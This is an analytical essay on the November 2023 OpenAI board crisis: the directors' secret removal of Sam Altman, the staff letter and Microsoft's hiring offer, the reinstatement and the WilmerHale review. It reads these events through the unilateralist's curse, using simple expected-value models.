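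Exhaustion may account for some of the silence. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors felt overwhelmed and "had limited bandwidth to engage with anyone, including Microsoft". That is believable, as three of the four had other jobs and all were facing a worldwide news story. Exhaustion accounts for unanswered emails but not for the lack of an explanation, which the directors could have prepared in the weeks before the firing. They also had time to write a second statement on Sunday. If they expected Murati to reassure the staff, they may have thought they would not need an explanation.

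Later testimony makes it hard to maintain that the directors had no good reasons, as many people concluded at the time. But they may have stayed silent because they were unsure how well their evidence would stand up, which is a less flattering explanation than legal caution. Sutskever had not spoken to most of the people named in his memo, and any of them might have publicly contradicted it as soon as it came out. None of the directors has given this reason, but it would connect their silence to their earlier secrecy. Directors who cannot check an accusation for fear of a leak will also find it hard to publish, because their opponents will be the first to test it properly.

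### When secrecy rules out pooling

Like the HIV scientists, the directors had an excuse for not consulting widely. If they were right about Altman, telling him, or anyone likely to tell him, would have left them unable to act on what they knew.

How good the excuse was depends on the stakes. Take the earlier case in which the four directors share a single judgement, right 84% of the time, and have come out in favour of removal. If they act at once, the odds that they are right are about 5 to 1. Now suppose that they first ask an outsider who is just as reliable and judges independently, and go ahead only if the outsider agrees. The odds rise to 28 to 1, but there is a probability q that Altman finds out and prevents the removal. Count a justified removal as 1, a wrongful one as −L and no removal as 0. The two policies are then worth

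Act at once: 0.84 − 0.16L

Ask first: (1 − q)(0.71 − 0.025L)

The table gives the highest risk of a leak at which asking is still worthwhile.

| Harm of a wrongful removal, relative to the benefit of a justified one (L) | Highest acceptable risk of a leak (q) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 92% |

If a wrongful removal would do as much harm as a justified one would do good, the directors gain nothing by asking the outsider, even if a leak is impossible. When the outsider disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so it makes no difference on average whether they go ahead. Any risk of a leak therefore makes secrecy better. But if a wrongful removal would do three times as much harm, the directors should ask unless the chance of a leak is close to 50%.

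A mistaken firing that might also break up the company plausibly belongs in the lower half of the table. But a leak could have been worse than leaving Altman in place, because he might have used the warning to remove Toner and secure a lasting majority. That lowers the acceptable risk. The directors could reasonably have disagreed about how to weigh these considerations, but it is doubtful that the balance favoured asking nobody at all.

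Bostrom and colleagues also do not excuse people who cannot talk to each other, since they can still imagine a vote. The directors would have had to imagine the reaction of several hundred employees, many of whom admired Altman and had money at stake. Sutskever did not foresee that reaction, so he either did not try to imagine it or got it badly wrong.

Some of the failure to consult had nothing to do with secrecy. Sutskever testified that speaking to the people named in his memo had not occurred to him, and he did not say he feared that one of them would tell Altman. Murati already knew the secret, but the directors still seem not to have asked her the most useful questions. She later testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She had an interest in saying so, because she had helped start the process and then turned against its result, but the evidence supports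 her on this point.

The excuse for secrecy also stopped applying at noon on Friday, when Altman was told. From then on the directors had only their sources to protect, and they could have explained the rest of their case to the executives and listened to the response. A good case might have persuaded some of them. If the case was bad, the directors would have found out on the first day, when reversing the decision would have done much less damage than it did by Tuesday. Instead, the staff had to judge the firing with almost none of the directors' evidence, and most of them already thought highly of Altman.

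## The employees' letter and Microsoft's offer

Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers resigned on Friday within hours of the announcement, as Brockman had done. That weekend Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too, in an email that GeekWire found among court documents. Most of the staff, including Murati, publicly declared their support for the two men on Saturday night, which SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* calls "the night of a hundred hearts". Many of them did so by posting a heart on social media.

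Murati was interim chief executive by then, and she used the position to try to bring both men back. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, reported that she was negotiating for them to return in different roles and that the effort failed. She may have already rehired Altman, because when he asked her on Sunday night whether D'Angelo knew she had done so, she said yes. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear that night, and dozens of employees announced they were leaving.

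A letter to the board was already in preparation. Field reports that in the same exchange of texts, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter". The letter was therefore not a purely spontaneous protest by staff who wanted Altman back, since he knew about it in advance and was discussing its timing with Murati, whose name came first on it. The texts do not show that Altman wrote the letter or that anyone signed it unwillingly.

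### Demands, threat and numbers

The signers wanted all the existing directors to resign after reinstating Altman and Brockman and appointing two new lead independent directors. They suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd for the new seats. Hurd was one of the three directors who had left the board earlier that year.

Most of the employees' complaints were about how the directors had behaved. In their letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* prints in full, they wrote that the process of removing Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported their complaint that the company's leaders had asked for specifics and received no written evidence. The employees did not claim that Altman had been honest with the board, and few of them could have known whether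 he had.

The threat was less definite than many headlines suggested. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. But they then said they would take this step "imminently" unless the board met their demands. Nobody resigned by signing, and The Guardian accurately reported that the staff said they might walk out.

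The number of signatures rose throughout Monday 20 November. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 out of 700 employees, and The Guardian soon reported nearly all 700. The most precise later figure is 745 out of 770, or about 97%, while Field gives more than 750. Reporters disagreed about both totals, but by the end at most a few dozen employees had not signed.

### How Microsoft made the threat credible

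Satya Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning that he had "one idea". By 8:25 that evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported that the company's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and were ready to file the papers as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Overnight from Sunday to Monday, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and their colleagues would join Microsoft.

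Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, as Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. That sum would have matched the employees' pay and the OpenAI shares they had been promised but did not yet own. It was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and averaged about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though senior researchers would presumably have received far more than the rest.

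Without an offer like Microsoft's, a mass resignation would have been hard to organise. Each employee would have had to give up pay and promised shares without knowing whether colleagues would do the same, and those who left might have scattered among several companies. Altman and Brockman could have founded a start-up, but SemiAnalysis thought this would probably have delayed their work by more than a year. Microsoft could offer the same leaders, the same colleagues and plenty of computing power, and it already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology.

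Helen Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave en masse and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). It also "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to serve the charity's mission. They could no longer assume that they would keep control of the research if they held out, because most of the researchers might continue it at Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

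Nadella told the jury he made the offer because employees were already planning to quit in large numbers, and he did not want them to start a separate company or be recruited elsewhere. He was also worried that Altman and Brockman might go to Google or to Musk's company xAI, according to Courthouse News. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Scott's email supports Nadella's claim that the unrest came before the offer, but the offer strengthened the staff's threat whether or not Nadella intended it to.

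Nobody knows how many of the signers would have gone. The $25 billion estimate became public only through the lawsuit, and on Monday the signers had been assured of jobs but had no contracts. That morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team, saying it was important not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk. She evidently did not expect everyone to move to Microsoft together. But losing even half the signers would have crippled OpenAI, wherever they went.

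### Why people signed

Employees certainly signed the letter partly because they believed in Altman. Pachocki and the others who resigned on Friday gave up their jobs before Microsoft had offered them anything, which is better evidence of loyalty than signing a letter. The heart emojis that employees posted on Saturday are weaker evidence, because people could support Altman's return without trusting him. Murati posted her support two days after the directors had told her of their decision, which rested largely on her own complaints about his honesty.

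The letter's text supports anger at the directors more than any other motive for signing, since most of it concerns their competence and their failure to give reasons. But a few people drafted it for hundreds to sign, and Altman's admirers and critics could both endorse a complaint about process.

Many employees also feared for the company. Toner said in May 2024 that people inside OpenAI had heard there were only two options: either Altman returned immediately with a new board, or the company would be destroyed. She thought there were others, but understood why people who loved their teams and their work went along. This explanation suits her, because it means that the staff were not rejecting the board's judgement of Altman, but it also fits the executives' warnings to the directors that weekend.

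Toner also mentioned money. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer, in which employees could sell their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The firing put the sale in doubt. Thrive was reportedly among the investors seeking Altman's return, and the sale went ahead once he was back. Employees with shares therefore had a strong financial reason to want the firing reversed.

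Money cannot explain everything, though. If the staff had carried out their threat, the shares they hoped to sell would have lost most of their value, and the staff would have depended on Microsoft to make up the loss. OpenAI was also growing so fast that it must have had many recent recruits with little to sell, and nearly all of them signed too. Nobody has published a comparison of signatures with shareholdings, which would be the obvious way to measure how much the money mattered.

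Pressure from colleagues probably grew as the day went on. The first few hundred people to sign took some risk, since the board might have survived and held it against them. The last few hundred risked almost nothing by signing, but refusing would have made them conspicuous, and they had good reason to expect Altman to be their boss again, at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Toner alleged that employees who had seen Altman retaliate against critics were afraid to oppose his return. This is hard to test, because there is no public list of reluctant signers and frightened people would be unlikely to come forward. Either way, the early signatures are better evidence of what employees believed than the late ones.

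Even an employee who thought that Altman deserved to lose his job could have had a good reason to sign. Count a removal that lasts as worth 1, Altman's return as 0 and the collapse of the company as −D. If r is the probability that the company collapses unless he returns, keeping him out is worth

(1 − r) − rD

This falls below zero once r is greater than 1/(1 + D). If a collapse would do five times as much harm as a lasting removal would do good, someone who fully agreed with the directors should still want Altman back once the risk of collapse passes about 17%. By Monday afternoon, with more than 500 colleagues threatening to leave, the risk must have looked much higher. Each signature increased the risk, which gave the next person a stronger reason to sign.

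### Sutskever's change of side

Sutskever seems to have reasoned in much this way. He signed the letter early on Monday, four days after voting to remove Altman, even though it demanded that the whole board resign, including him. He also publicly regretted his "participation in the board's actions". At the trial he said he had supported Altman's return because "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He still stood by his charge that Altman had shown a pattern of lying.

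His estimate of the consequences had changed. Reuters reports that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, so by Monday he had a lot to catch up on. The brief merger talks with Anthropic, which he had opposed, may also have influenced him.

His shares are a less convincing explanation. He testified that on the Saturday after the firing he was not worried about losing them. That is surprising given the size of the stake, which he valued at about $5 billion as of November 2025 and about $7 billion at the trial, according to Reuters. But he already owned the shares on Thursday, when he voted for a removal that put them at risk.

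The formula may also explain why the same news did not change Toner's mind. She thought that even the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission, which amounts to setting D near zero. On that view, even a high risk of collapse would not justify bringing Altman back. Sutskever thought a collapse would be a disaster, so a moderate risk was enough for him.

Sutskever's signature deprived the three independent directors of the only colleague who worked at OpenAI and could have defended the decision to its researchers. They were still a majority of the four remaining directors, so Altman's supporters did not gain control of the board. Murati immediately saw that the signature mattered, and texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked whether it was for real this time, she replied that Sutskever had "signed our petition".

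### Murati's change of side

Murati gave her own explanation in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter*. She said she had given the directors feedback when they asked for it, and "I stand by that." She agreed to become interim chief executive, but then realised that the board's decision to fire Altman was "potentially catastrophic for the company" and that she had to act quickly to hold the team together. In retrospect, she would have "paused more on understanding the transition plan", which she said did not exist.

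These statements are consistent, since a person can believe both that a chief executive misleads colleagues and that dismissing him without a plan will ruin the company. Fortune (2024) mentions her earlier denial that she had complained to the board, which also fits these statements if she meant that the directors had approached her first.

Toner's account is much less favourable. She testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing, and had shown no interest in telling her team about her part in it. Murati had reasons to keep quiet about that. Her colleagues were furious about the firing and did not know that she had supplied much of the evidence. By one account, Altman told her that his team was looking for damaging information about the people responsible for his removal, including her. Altman says he does not remember telling her this.

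The messages from that weekend show that Murati was working for Altman's return, but not whether she did so to save the company or to protect herself. Her later conduct slightly favours the first explanation. By June 2026 she was running a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and had no obvious need to please him. She avoided saying whether she still trusted him, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*, but she still defended the decision to bring him back.

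Murati also said that OpenAI would "quite likely" have "imploded" if she had not acted as she did, but the interviewer had asked only what would have happened if she had done nothing. It would be more revealing to ask what would have happened if she had told Friday's staff meeting that she shared the directors' concerns and asked for time. The company might still have collapsed, since the resignations began that night. But she was one of the few people whose choices could change the risk of collapse, so she cannot treat it as simply a fact she had to respond to.

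### A verdict or a veto?

Under the principle of conformity, people should give weight to what others think before they act alone. On one reading, the directors should have imagined a staff vote beforehand, and the letter showed that about 97% would have voted against them. On another, the staff spoiled a lawful decision by withholding their cooperation.

The number of signatures is consistent with both readings. Suppose that each of the 770 employees independently estimated the value of removing Altman, with standard normal errors as in the earlier examples, and signed if the estimate was below zero. For 745 to sign, the estimates would have to average about −1.85. That average is the sum of the true value, V*, and any bias the employees shared, and the count doesn't show how much each contributed. The firing could have been a bad mistake (V* = −1.85) and the staff unbiased, or it could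 have been right (V* = +1) and something the employees had in common lowered all their estimates by 2.85.

Chance errors by individuals don't plausibly explain the number of signatures. If the firing was right and the employees judged it independently and without bias, only about 16% of them, or 122 people, would have signed. So if the employees were wrong, their errors were correlated. Their shared circumstances could have misled them. They knew Altman mostly as a successful leader, many had shares to sell, and almost none had seen the directors' evidence.

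Bostrom and colleagues discuss several ways to decide who should have a vote, and each leads to a different result here. The simplest is to include only those who can undertake the initiative. Only the directors could dismiss Altman, so under this rule the staff had no vote. The rule is convenient because it is usually easy to see who qualifies, but it excludes the people the directors needed to make the dismissal work.

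Who was competent to judge the firing depends on the question. The directors were better placed to know whether Altman had misled them, while the employees knew much more about whether the company could function without him, and each of them knew best whether he or she would leave. The letter was therefore strong evidence about the consequences of the firing but very weak evidence about Altman's candour. The directors could reasonably have accepted the employees' view of the consequences without accepting their view of his candour.

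A vote of everyone affected would have had to include far more people than OpenAI's employees, because the directors' primary duty was to humanity. The employees had their jobs and savings at stake, but 770 people at an AI company are a small and atypical sample of humanity. Nobody asked everyone else, and outnumbering the board did not entitle the staff to speak for them.

The paper's case for excluding a country that would ignore the result of a vote on geoengineering also counts against the employees. They wanted the directors to follow the staff's judgement but did not promise to accept an outcome they disliked. They demanded that the directors resign before anyone had investigated the allegations. But the directors could hardly complain of unfairness, since they had given the staff no chance to take part in a decision that both sides would accept.

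The principle applies to spoilers too, so the employees should have been more reluctant to block the decision than their own opinions suggested. Perhaps they should have deferred to the board, which had the authority to decide, especially as they had signed papers accepting that the charter came before their financial interests. But this argument has limits, because refusing to work for an organisation is a much more ordinary freedom than releasing a virus or vetoing a UN resolution, and accepting the charter's priority did not oblige anyone to stay.

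No single employee could spoil the firing either. One resignation, even a senior one, would not have brought Altman back, and Pachocki's did not. In Bostrom and colleagues' examples of spoiling, the most pessimistic person decides the outcome, but the employees needed hundreds of people to agree. That requirement protects against one person's misjudgement, as the board's four-vote requirement did, but not against a mistake that hundreds of people share.

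Microsoft, by contrast, could act without anyone's agreement, by making its offer or, subject to its contracts, withholding computing power. According to a 2019 OpenAI memo quoted by GeekWire, it also had an effective veto over certain "Major Decisions", including mergers. If that right still applied in 2023, Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger with Anthropic by itself. It had no such right over the choice of chief executive, but it gained much of the same power by making the staff's threat credible.

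Another reason Microsoft fits the model badly is that its aim was not clearly the common good. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the company's planning documents from early 2023 targeted a $92 billion return on an investment of about $13 billion. Nadella may have believed that a stable OpenAI was good for the world, but he also had a duty to Microsoft's shareholders. If removing Altman had been good for humanity and bad for Microsoft, there is little reason to think he would have stood aside.

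The employees are harder to classify. They invoked the mission throughout their letter, and many had joined OpenAI because they believed in it, but their shares gave them a private interest in the outcome that the independent directors did not have. The condition that everyone shares an aim therefore holds fairly well for the four directors, only partly for the staff, and hardly at all for Microsoft.

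Other companies might also have offered to hire OpenAI's staff, as Microsoft did. Nadella said in his deposition that the "worst outcome" would have been for the staff to leave and "go to our competition". If Google or xAI had been willing to hire most of the team, the directors would have faced much the same threat. Any one of several rich companies could have undermined the firing by itself if it wanted the researchers enough. That resembles a unilateralist situation, but the companies would have been bidding for talent in their own interest, so the auction behind the winner's curse is a better comparison.

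## How the decision was undone and what that cost

According to Bostrom and colleagues, the curse is milder when people can undo an action. A board can formally undo the dismissal of a chief executive by reappointing the same person, but many of the effects may remain. Altman got his job back, and nearly all the staff stayed. However, three of the directors who had fired him lost their seats, the employees had discovered how much power they held, and any later board would know what had happened to the board that fired Altman.

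### The search for a new chief executive

The directors had no permanent successor ready when they fired Altman. Dastin and Dugar (2023) reported in *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* that the directors first offered the job to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and proposed merging the two companies. He declined both. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*, the directors then turned to other executives, including Nat Friedman, formerly of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI. Both reportedly refused, and the directors settled on Emmett Shear.

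A search like this can also produce a winner's curse. If several candidates estimate how good a job is, and the board offers it to them in turn until one accepts, that person may be the one who has overestimated it most. Not every refusal reflected badly on OpenAI, since Amodei already had a company to run, but by Sunday evening the refusals should have made both the directors and Shear more cautious.

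Shear, whom the directors had chosen as chief executive, seems to have been cautious, and he soon asked for the inquiry they had skipped. He said he would have someone investigate how they had removed Altman, and reportedly threatened to resign unless they gave him their evidence. The threat seems slightly inconsistent with his public statement that he had asked for their reasons before taking the job, though he may have heard the reasons and still wanted proof.

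Shear's appointment angered the staff, but he was useful to both sides because he had played no part in the firing and owed Altman nothing. He held the post for about two days, and Altman later thanked him for "a key and constructive role" in reaching the agreement that ended Shear's tenure.

### The talks with Anthropic

Accounts of the merger talks conflict on who started them. On the Monday after the firing, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that OpenAI's directors had approached Amodei as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact. But he described the proposal as Anthropic's, and said it was to merge with OpenAI "and take over its leadership". He had heard about it from Toner on a call between the directors.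 A second call followed with Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person from Anthropic.

Toner replied on social media that "this part is false" and that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her reply but overstates what Sutskever said, claiming that he had identified her as the person who suggested the merger. The reports from 2023 are the best evidence that the directors made the first approach, because reporters wrote them within days, but their sources were anonymous and none of them identified the director who made contact.

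Sutskever and Toner also disagree about who liked the idea. Sutskever remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive" than he was, and Toner as the most supportive, but he could not definitely recall anyone arguing for a merger. Toner disputes that the others supported it. In testimony that Elizabeth Lopatto reported for The Verge during the trial, Toner said, "I thought it was an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". It is not clear whether she meant the merger or the idea of making Amodei chief executive. Sutskever was so opposed to a merger that he could easily have mistaken his colleagues' willingness to discuss it for support.

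OpenAI's lawyer hinted at another explanation for the talks. She had Sutskever confirm that Toner was once associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and that Holden Karnofsky, who had also been associated with it, is married to Daniela Amodei. These ties are a fair reason to ask about a conflict of interest, but they don't show who proposed what. The directors also had a reason to consider a merger because OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. Nobody had shown that Anthropic was that close in November 2023, but a director who took the promise seriously would have found a merger less outlandish than an investor would.

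Sutskever recalled that the talks ended because Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised "practical obstacles". He did not know what these were, but some are easy to guess. Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, while OpenAI depended on Microsoft, which may have had the right to veto a merger. OpenAI's researchers were also threatening to leave, and without them Anthropic would have gained much less from a merger.

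Within two days of dismissing Altman, a decision that was going badly, the same few people were discussing a merger with Anthropic, again without consulting the staff or Microsoft. A merger would have been a larger change and far harder to undo than the dismissal of one person, but this time they could not have acted alone. Anthropic could refuse, and so, probably, could Microsoft. If the merger was a bad idea, the need for other people's consent protected OpenAI from it with almost no harm.

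### The agreement of 21 November

Under the agreement, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined him, with Taylor as chair. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to the board, and Murati became chief technology officer again. Reuters reported that Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman, so he formally took part in both the firing and the reinstatement. Fortune (2023) dates Altman's official return to Wednesday 29 November.

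That day Altman and Taylor also told the staff, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that an independent committee of the board would oversee a review of what had happened. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024.

Altman had repeatedly insisted that every director who supported his removal should resign, and he had reportedly wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing. He got neither, and he accepted an inquiry and the loss of his board seat. The directors got surprisingly good terms, given that about 97% of the staff wanted them gone. Their legal authority had not been enough to keep Altman out, but they could still bargain with it because only they could lawfully appoint their successors.

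How much the directors gained depends partly on how independent the newcomers were. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's ability to make "disinterested decisions" about Altman, who had proposed Taylor for the board before the firing. In his message to the staff, Altman thanked Taylor, Summers, Will Hurd and Brian Chesky for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. Taylor and Summers were about to oversee an inquiry into his conduct. Sutskever, however, testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

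The staff had wanted Hurd on the new board as well. Heath quotes Toner's testimony that Altman had earlier suggested personally donating to Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. She recalled the amount as several hundred thousand dollars. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman this seemed very inappropriate, and he did not go ahead. The episode shows why it mattered that D'Angelo kept his seat. He was the only member of the new board who had supervised Altman before, and he knew what the old board had objected to.

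### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the special committee that ran the inquiry. They interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm examined the complaints that had reached the old board and others it found itself. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman had led to the firing. The lawyers ruled out several other causes: fears about unsafe or insecure products, the speed at which OpenAI was moving, its finances, and anything it had told investors, customers or business partners. They also concluded that the directors' announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" their decision and the reasons for it. This means that the directors believed Altman had not been candid with them, but it leaves open whether he had been.

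The lawyers criticised the process, finding that the directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning the people most affected, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner's testimony fits this. Lopatto reported that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side of the story, and that the directors had not looked at the two men's personnel files. WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected the firing to ease problems in OpenAI's management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the old board "acted in good faith". Taylor chaired the board that replaced them, so his statement is useful support for treating the directors as well-meaning, as the model of the curse requires.

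The review's best-known finding is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a weak statement, although Altman's supporters could take it as an acquittal. Very little that a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss him, and boards often dismiss people for conduct that does not require it. The lawyers also found that the directors had acted within their discretion. Together, the findings mean that the board was free to fire Altman or keep him, so they do not settle whether firing him was a mistake.

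OpenAI never released a full report on the inquiry. Farrow and Marantz wrote in The New Yorker that this surprised many employees and executives, who had expected one. Altman recalled that the directors who joined later had received oral briefings about it, but a person involved disputed this. It is also unclear what the lawyers delivered. OODA Loop wrote that they had "submitted their report", while OpenAI mentioned only that they had briefed the special committee several times. If they gave their findings only orally, later directors who wanted to check them would have had to rely on the memories of those who were briefed.

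Lawyers often avoid written findings because opponents may obtain them in a lawsuit, and Musk had sued OpenAI the week before. A published report could also have exposed employees who had spoken in confidence. These are reasons to leave out names or details, but OpenAI's summary addresses none of the allegations. Two years later, Musk's lawyers were questioning witnesses about the same allegations in court.

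At the same time, the board announced that Altman would rejoin it. It also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and set up new committees, including one on OpenAI's mission. The hotline might have helped employees who were afraid to complain about Altman openly. But none of the changes OpenAI listed would have required the directors of 2023 to investigate a complaint, hear the chief executive's side or prepare a successor before dismissing him.

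D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman, and less than four months later he was on a board that declared its full confidence in Altman. He may not have changed his mind about Altman's honesty. By then everyone knew what removing Altman could do to the company, which was what the directors had known least about in November.

### The power to dismiss Altman, before and after

On paper, Altman became easier to dismiss after he returned. The table applies the earlier assumptions (V* is −1 for a wrong removal and +1 for a right one, and every director except Altman and Brockman is open-minded) to each version of the board. It also relies on the assumption that a simple majority was enough to remove him until October 2025.

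| Period | Votes needed to dismiss Altman | Wrong removal goes ahead | Right removal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Four of six, with two certain to vote no | 0.06% | 50% |
| Late November 2023 to March 2024 | Two of three | 7% | 7% |
| From March 2024, at first | Four of seven, with one certain to vote no | 0.7% | 5% |
| Since October 2025 | Two-thirds of non-employee directors (four, if there are six) | 0.7% | 5% |

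During the WilmerHale review that winter, two of the three directors could have voted Altman out, and one of them had already voted to remove him once. Nobody expected it to happen. The figures are based on the assumption that each director would judge a new case on its merits, but Taylor and Summers had joined under an agreement to bring Altman back. They also knew that the staff had threatened to leave and that Microsoft had been willing to hire them.

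Altman used to say in public that the board could fire him and that this was important. Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that this power now meant very little in practice, because Altman effectively controlled OpenAI. That would be a large loss even if no later board wanted to fire him. Boards rarely dismiss chief executives, but the threat of dismissal lets them insist on answers. A chief executive has less reason to fear that threat after a dismissal has failed so publicly.

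Mowshowitz may be too pessimistic, though. The 2023 firing failed after the directors had skipped the inquiry, given the staff no evidence and told Microsoft almost nothing. Its failure is only limited evidence about how a board would fare with a written investigation, a willing successor and a statement ready for the staff. The employees also had a share sale at stake that month, and a later board could wait until such a sale was over.

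In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and replace the company's directors. The power to dismiss the chief executive passed to the company's board. The charity could still remove Altman indirectly, by replacing the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. But almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure took effect, so the charity's directors would first have had to replace themselves on the company's board.

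Musk later sued to have Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and sought $150 billion in damages, Reuters reported. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported the outcome in May 2026. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the choice of chief executive remained with OpenAI's directors. By then investors were discussing a stock market listing that might value the company at $1 trillion, more than ten times its value in November 2023, so a new crisis would put far more money at risk.

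### What was already under way

Investors' claims on OpenAI were growing well before November 2023, so the firing can't be blamed for everything that later happened to the company's charity. Heath quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers about the agreement Microsoft signed in 2023. It gave Microsoft 49% of OpenAI's profits and the charity 2% until outside investors had received everything due to them, which came to $261 billion. The cap on Microsoft's return from its latest investment started at $60 billion and rose by 20% a year. After ten increases, it would stand at about $370 billion. Musk's lawyers chose these terms to help their case, but OpenAI and Microsoft had the contract and could have corrected any mistake. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps altogether, which greatly extended a shift in investors' favor that had begun before the firing.

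The directors had also been trying for months to enlarge the board, and Taylor was already a candidate. The firing determined whose candidates would get the seats.

Departures are harder to attribute. In his message of 29 November, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee", and Jakub Pachocki and two other researchers who had resigned were back. But within a year, the two executives who had given the directors their evidence against Altman had both left. Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati left that September. Several safety researchers also left. Mowshowitz calls this a purge and thinks Altman's increased power was a major cause. He may be right about some of the departures, but by 2024 OpenAI's researchers could raise billions of dollars for their own companies, so some would probably have left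 under any chief executive.

The clearest loss was the independent directors' power to block decisions. As long as D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner kept their seats and agreed, no majority could form without them, so they could have stopped a restructuring that they thought betrayed the charity's mission. Of the three, only D'Angelo kept his seat after the firing.

That loss may have been coming anyway. If Altman had removed Toner that October, the independent directors would have lost their blocking vote without a public crisis. But the deadlock could also have lasted for years, since Altman could not fill the empty seats without their agreement. How much the directors lost by firing him therefore depends on whether he would have managed to remove Toner. After Sutskever turned against him, he probably lacked the votes.

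### A short tug-of-war

Bostrom and colleagues warn that when people can undo one another's actions, they may waste effort in a tug-of-war. OpenAI looked much like this for five days. Its chief executive changed three times, from Altman to Murati, then to Shear, then back to Altman. On Saturday the directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but then missed the deadline. On Sunday Murati apparently rehired him, and the directors replaced her with Shear that night.

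The direct damage was modest. Even if all 770 employees had done no work for all five days, OpenAI would have lost a little over 1% of a year's work. Altman said OpenAI had not lost a single customer. Nadella testified that the drama had been drowning out what customers cared about. He had told an interviewer at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", to reassure people who asked whether everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

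The greater danger was that each side kept escalating. The directors went from replacing one person to discussing a merger, and the employees from posting hearts to threatening to leave. Microsoft went from stating its support for Murati to preparing a subsidiary that might have cost it $25 billion. None of these larger steps was completed. The escalation stopped because the directors gave up three of their four seats, and with them the power to respond. Bostrom and colleagues' warning fits the five days well, but they assume that both sides can keep reversing each other, which OpenAI's directors could not do after giving up those seats.

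The chance to undo a mistake is normally a protection, but only if people use it mainly on mistakes. Count a justified removal that lasts as 1, no removal as 0, and any removal that others reverse as −0.5, for the disruption and the lasting damage. Suppose, as before, that the four directors share one judgement and are right 84% of the time. Suppose too that others always reverse a wrongful removal, and reverse a justified one with probability s. Removing the chief executive is then worth

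0.84(1 − s) − 0.5(0.84s + 0.16) = 0.76 − 1.26s

If others reverse only wrongful removals (s = 0), removal is worth 0.76. Its value falls to zero if they also reverse about 60% of justified removals, and to −0.5 if they reverse all of them. If removals were permanent and a wrongful one did as much harm as a justified one did good, removal would be worth 0.68, so being able to reverse it is an improvement only if s is below about 6%. If a permanent wrongful removal did three times as much harm, that limit would be about 32%.

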